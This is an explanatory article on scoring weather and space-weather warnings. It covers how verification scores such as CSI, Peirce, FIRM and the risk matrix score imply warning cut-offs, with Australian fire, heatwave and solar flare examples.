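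For the critical success index, suppose a forecaster issues one more alert at probability p. On average this adds p to the hits and 1 − p to the false alarms, so the index (CSI) rises only if p / (1 − p) is greater than its current value. The cut-off is therefore

CSI / (1 + CSI),

which can never exceed 50%. It is the same cut-off that the F1 score rewards, and it depends on how well the forecaster has done so far. A forecaster with an index of 0.6 for the next day should warn at 37.5%, and one with an index of 0.2 for five days ahead should warn at 17%. A service that wants more certainty before it issues early warnings, to avoid retracting them, would be using a score that pushes the other way.

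The Peirce score has a simpler cut-off. An extra alert raises the detection term by p divided by the number of events, and raises the quiet-day term by 1 − p divided by the number of quiet days. With a base rate of o, the alert is worth issuing if

p / o > (1 − p) / (1 − o), or p > o.

The score therefore rewards warning whenever the probability exceeds the base rate. That suits a user whose cost–loss ratio equals the base rate. For an event that occurs on 1% of days, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, whatever the event is.

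The Gerrity score, a popular measure for forecasts with several categories, is identical to the Peirce score when there are only two. With three categories, the condition for issuing the top level depends on the base rates of all three, and a service could hardly explain it to the public. Forecasters also have to guess what the base rates will be by the end of the scoring period. If they know nothing about the climate, the best cut-off for the two-category score is (events so far + 1) / (forecasts so far + 2). This gives 50% for the first forecast and 2% after 98 forecasts and one event.

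The extremal dependence score is an extreme case because its optimal cut-off is zero. Taggart and colleagues note that researchers had recently used it to assess the German weather service's short-range warning system. The score's inventors recommend calculating it only after adjusting the forecasts so that the number of alerts equals the number of events.

### How an annual target can distort warnings

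The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's fire weather targets are a probability of detection of at least 0.7 and a false alarm ratio of at most 0.4, and neither measure is useful alone. In simulations with perfectly calibrated forecasts, Taggart and colleagues find that issuing a warning when the forecast probability reaches about 30% is a workable way to start the year. Problems arise later in the year, when forecasters can see which target they are about to miss.

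Suppose a region has had 20 days of dangerous fire weather with a month of the reporting year left. Its forecasters warned of 18 and raised 14 false alarms, so their probability of detection is 0.90 and their false alarm ratio is 0.44. If four more dangerous days come, the forecasters can miss all of them and still finish with a probability of detection of 0.75. To bring the false alarm ratio down to 0.4, they need three more hits and no more false alarms. Their best strategy is to warn only when they are nearly certain, so they would not warn on a day with a 50% chance of dangerous fire weather, although they would have done so at the start of the year.

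Forecasters with 12 hits, 8 misses and 2 false alarms have the opposite incentive. Their false alarm ratio is only 0.14, but they have too few hits to meet the detection target, so they have reason to warn at the slightest risk. In both cases, the targets change the forecasters' incentives even though nothing has changed for the people living near the fires.

Taggart and colleagues also note that a very accurate forecasting system will meet the targets with almost any cut-off, so its operators have little reason to improve it or to choose the cut-off carefully. They add that regions where dangerous days are rarer need better forecasts to meet the same targets, so differences in results between regions partly reflect their climates.

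### Solar flares and the 50% assumption

Solar flares are bursts of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt radio and endanger astronauts. Each day, the US Space Weather Prediction Center issues the probability of at least one M-class flare, and of at least one X-class flare, the strongest kind, for each of the next three days. Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, checked 26 years of these forecasts and concluded that they are poorly calibrated and no better than very simple methods, such as predicting that tomorrow will be like today.

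Bloomfield, Higgins and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking of Solar Flare Forecasting Methods*, argued for making the true skill statistic the standard for comparing flare forecasts. Camporeale and Berger base part of their case on the cut-off at which each set of forecasts gets its highest value of this statistic. They expect this cut-off to be "close to 0.5" for a well-calibrated forecast, but find much lower values, which they take as evidence of "substantial calibration issues".

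| | M-class | X-class |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a flare (base rate) | 20.6% | 2.6% |
| Best cut-off, one day ahead | 20% | 5% |
| Best cut-off, two days ahead | 20% | 5% |
| Best cut-off, three days ahead | 15% | 5% |

This inference is wrong because the true skill statistic is the Peirce score, whose best cut-off for calibrated forecasts is the base rate, not 50%. The M-class cut-offs for one and two days ahead are as close to the base rate of 20.6% as the center's five-point steps allow. For X-class flares, the center issues no probabilities between 2% and 5%, so 5% is the first available value above the base rate. Only the 15% cut-off for M-class flares three days ahead indicates a calibration error, since it implies that flares followed those 15% forecasts more than 20.6% of the time.

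The simple methods in the same study also have low cut-offs. A logistic regression based on sunspots and recent flares does best with a cut-off of 17 or 18% for M-class flares and 2 or 3% for X-class flares. Camporeale and Berger describe these cut-offs as more moderate and a sign of better calibration, although all the X-class values are below the center's 5%.

They also conclude from the low X-class cut-offs that the forecasts are "systematically under-confident", but their own comparison of stated probabilities with observed frequencies shows the reverse. M-class forecasts for the next day were well calibrated over the whole range, and X-class forecasts were overconfident, especially above 20%. When the center gave an X-class flare at least a 50% chance, one followed only 39% of the time. The paper's criticism of the X-class probabilities is therefore partly right, but the low cut-offs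 do not support it. Camporeale and Berger drafted much of the text with ChatGPT, but their published prompts show that the misreading was their own. In one, they told the chatbot that the low thresholds indicated "a very badly calibrated prediction".

The comparison with simple methods has a similar weakness. The center's forecasts had the highest true skill statistic for both classes and all three lead times when each method used its own best cut-off. One day ahead, they scored 0.61 for X-class flares, and the next best method scored 0.45. The simple methods matched or beat the center's forecasts on other measures, such as F1. For X-class flares, the center's F1 score was 0.13 with a cut-off of 50% and 0.14 with one of 5%, against 0.21 for repeating today's outcome. But the best cut-off for F1 probably lies between 5% and 50%, and the study does not report the center's F1 score there.

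The low cut-off also explains many of the false alarms in the study. After more than 30 days without an X-class flare, a 5% cut-off produced 56 hits, 10 misses and 1,257 false alarms. Camporeale and Berger object both to the misses, which could kill an astronaut, and to the false alarms, which could lead mission planners to ignore the forecast. Changing the cut-off would reduce one only by increasing the other. They know that the true skill statistic can hide many false alarms when events are rare, and they criticise other flare researchers for reporting it alone. A mission planner should instead base the cut-off on the cost of postponing a spacewalk and the harm from a flare during one.

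### A penalty that matches the cut-off

A service can avoid these problems by deriving the score from its cut-off. Call the cut-off t. As in the river town's scores before weighting, a false alarm gets a penalty of t, a miss gets a penalty of 1 − t, and a correct forecast gets none. If the probability of the event is p, the expected penalties are

alert: (1 − p)t; no alert: p(1 − t).

The first minus the second is t − p, so alerting has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is greater than t.

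This makes the penalty a consistent score, meaning forecasters get their best expected result by following the forecast directive. The penalty doesn't depend on the base rate, past performance or the time of year. The table gives the total penalty on the 1,000 invented forecasts for three directives.

| Cut-off the forecaster used | Directive: warn at 10% | Directive: warn at 25% | Directive: warn at 50% |
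|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53 | 80 | 125 |
| 25% | 61 | 64 | 69 |
| 50% | 86 | 74 | 54 |

In each column, the forecaster who used the directive's cut-off has the lowest penalty. The penalties also measure regret as a fraction of the amount at stake. For the contractor with a 10% cut-off and €100,000 at stake, a total penalty of 53 over 1,000 days means an average regret of €5,300 a day, which matches the earlier gap between the contractor's costs with these forecasts and with perfect ones.

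### Several warning levels

The fixed risk multicategorical (FIRM) score, developed by Taggart and colleagues, extends the penalty to several levels. The service chooses its severity thresholds, a single cut-off, and a weight for each threshold based on how important it is to be on the right side of it. The score is the weighted sum of the simple penalties at all the thresholds.

*The FIxed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) Score*, a guide to the open-source software package `scores`, uses wind warnings as an example. Gales start at 34 knots and storms at 48. The cut-off is 30%, and the gale threshold has twice the weight of the storm threshold.

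| Level issued | No gale | Gale | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Gale | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Storm | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

Issuing nothing before a storm is a miss at both thresholds, so the penalty is 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.7 = 2.1. (The guide mistakenly prints 2.3.) The forecaster minimises the expected penalty by issuing the highest level for which the probability of that level or worse exceeds 30%. This minimises the expected penalty at each threshold separately, so it also minimises the weighted sum of these penalties.

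The guide also shows why an unbiased wind forecast can produce poor warnings. It compares simulated forecasts that are right on average with the same forecasts raised by 5%. The raised forecasts have more false alarms but fewer misses, and their average FIRM penalty one day ahead is lower, at 0.076 instead of 0.085. A forecaster who warns only when the central estimate passes 34 knots is effectively using a 50% cut-off, and raising the forecast moves that cut-off closer to the directive's 30%.

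Some services would like to be lenient about near misses, since 51 mm of rain is hardly different from 49 mm. FIRM allows a smaller penalty when the observation falls close to the threshold, but this changes when forecasters should warn. They must then consider how far the rain may pass the threshold as well as how likely it is to do so. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 51 mm and a 70% chance of no rain, with a threshold of 50 mm and a cut-off of 25%. Under the ordinary penalty, the forecaster should warn, because 30% is above the cut-off. If the penalty grows with the distance from the threshold, up to 10 mm, the forecaster should not warn, because the rain would pass the threshold by only 1 mm and the penalty for missing it would be small.

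The other change is to use a different cut-off at each threshold. Taggart and colleagues give an example with cut-offs of 90% for the lower threshold and 10% for the higher one. If the probabilities of passing those thresholds are 84% and 16%, the first is below its cut-off and the second is above its cut-off. The lowest and highest levels then have the same expected penalty, which is smaller than the middle level's. They advise public services to keep one cut-off for all levels.

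### Heatwave warnings in Australia

Loveday and Carroll (2024), in *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, used FIRM to evaluate the forecasts behind Australia's heatwave warnings over four warm seasons. The service forecasts one of three categories for each of 90 districts: no warning, severe heatwave or extreme heatwave. Its cut-off is 50%, which makes misses and false alarms equally bad. The threshold for any warning has twice the weight of the threshold for an extreme heatwave warning.

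Across the country, the forecasts beat a service that never warned, but only up to two days ahead. The heat index covers three days, so the forecasts for the shortest lead times include one or two days of measured temperatures, which makes them much easier to get right. From one to six days ahead, most of the penalty came from forecasting too much heat. Of the heatwaves forecast two days ahead, 42% had disappeared from the forecast by the day itself.

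Forecasters had complained that the warnings flip-flopped. Loveday and Carroll first tested this with an index that counts reversals but ignores steady trends, and found that reversals were rare. When they counted all changes, they found that the actual problem was that forecasts changed mostly in one direction. Between two days and one day ahead, the service dropped 829 heatwave forecasts and added only 160. It often cancelled warnings at the peak of the hot weather. They propose correcting the bias with isotonic regression.

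The finding that never warning would have done better at long lead times depends on the 50% cut-off. Heatwaves kill more people in Australia than any other natural hazard, so many people would probably consider a miss worse than a false alarm. If a miss were three times as bad, the cut-off would be 25%, the score would penalise excess warnings less, and never warning would be easier to beat. The forecasts could still be biased, but the service might be useful further ahead than the published score suggests.

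### Scoring a risk matrix

Taggart and Wilke propose the risk matrix score to evaluate the likelihood bands that forecasters mark in a matrix. A matrix with three severity thresholds and three cut-offs has nine decision points, such as whether the chance of extreme rain is at least 10%. The score applies the simple penalty at each point and adds the results, weighted if the service chooses.

In the Sydney example, the forecaster chose "likely" for more than 100 mm of rain and "possible" for more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm. The city received 136 mm. The forecaster gets a penalty of 0.3 at 100 mm for not choosing "very likely", which has a cut-off of 70%, and 0.1 at each of the other two thresholds for choosing a category above "unlikely", for a total of 0.5. A forecaster who chose "unlikely" for all three thresholds would have got 1.8.

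A variant called the warning score counts only the decision points where the colour changes. Both scores treat each severity threshold separately, so they also work for services whose cut-offs differ between thresholds, such as the river town that warns at 50, 25 and 20%.

Taggart and Wilke tested both scores on an imaginary heat warning service with severity thresholds of 35, 37 and 40°C and cut-offs of 10, 30 and 50%. They generated a million daily temperatures by adding seasonal variation, the effect of large weather systems and a small local effect. Six invented forecasters had different information or followed different rules. Lower scores are better.

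| Forecaster | Information | Rule followed | Risk matrix score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeverWarnNate | Base rates only | The directive | 0.4178 | 0.2267 |
| SeasonalSam | Season | The directive | 0.1882 | 0.0984 |
| SynopticSally | Season and weather systems | The directive | 0.0658 | 0.0333 |
| RiskAverseRick | Same as Sally | Cut-offs of 5, 20 and 40% | 0.0689 | 0.0350 |
| RiskTolerantReena | Same as Sally | Cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60% | 0.0693 | 0.0352 |
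| PlayfulPranay | Same as Sally | Right colour, often the wrong likelihood | 0.2175 | 0.0333 |

Both scores rank the forecasters correctly. Sally beats Sam and Nate because she knows more, and beats Rick and Reena because she follows the directive. Pranay issues the same colours as Sally, so only the risk matrix score separates them.

Since consistency is a mathematical property, the test mainly shows how large the differences are. Using the wrong cut-offs made Rick's and Reena's scores only about 5% worse than Sally's, whereas Sam's lack of information nearly tripled the penalty. A service would need a lot of data to notice a forecaster like Rick. *The Risk Matrix Score*, another guide to the scores package, repeats the experiment with 10,000 days and three of the forecasters. The ranking is the same, but Nate's risk matrix score is 0.3963, about 5% lower than in the longer run, by chance.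 Comparing forecasters on the same days removes some of this noise, but warning services seldom have 10,000 independent cases.

### Murphy diagrams

A Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, plots each forecaster's simple penalty at every cut-off from 0 to 100%. Lower is better. If one forecaster's curve is below another's everywhere, every user is better off with the first forecaster. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the user's costs.

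The table gives five points from such a diagram. It compares the invented rain forecaster with someone who states the base rate of 12% every day, and assumes that users apply their own cut-offs to the stated probabilities.

| User's cut-off | Penalty with the invented forecasts | Penalty with 12% every day |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| 10% | 53.0 | 88.0 |
| 25% | 64.0 | 90.0 |
| 50% | 54.0 | 60.0 |
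| 67% | 40.4 | 39.6 |

The forecasts are much better for most users, but the curves cross near both ends, where the forecaster is miscalibrated. The 3% forecasts understate the risk and so mislead the user with a 4% cut-off, who would do better to protect every day.

The area under a Murphy curve, divided by the number of forecasts, is half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore gives equal weight to every cut-off from 0 to 100%, and this averaging can hide harm at a particular cut-off. The invented forecaster's Brier score is 0.086, which is better (lower) than the base-rate forecaster's 0.106, even though the forecasts harm the user with a 4% cut-off.

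### Weights and rare events

A consistent score still needs weights, which cannot be derived mathematically. The wrong weights do less harm than the wrong cut-off because they don't change the best decision on any given day, but they can lead a service to choose the wrong forecasting system. Taggart and Wilke compared two ensembles' forecasts of the heavy rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper at 177 rain gauges. ECMWF's ensemble scored better when all nine decision points had equal weight, but the Australian ensemble scored better when the only point that counted was a 10% chance of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke advise services to set the weights and tell forecasters before the evaluation, so that nobody can choose weights to favour a particular system.

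Equal weights tend to hide failures at the top level, because the cases that would expose them are rare. Taggart and colleagues suggest that a service unable to estimate the costs could make each weight inversely proportional to how often the threshold is passed. In the Swiss heat-warning data described in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022), about 3% of cases reach some warning level and 0.04% reach the highest. Weighting by rarity would make an error at the top threshold count 75 times as much as one at the lowest. The ratio of the actual harms may be very different, since rarity is only a rough guide to damage. The ranking of forecasters would also depend on a handful of hot days.

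Changing the weights in a score cannot make up for having too few events. In the New South Wales rainfall comparison, the average scores of the two systems differed on only 32 of 731 days. A service that reports a score for its red warnings should therefore state how many separate events the score is based on.
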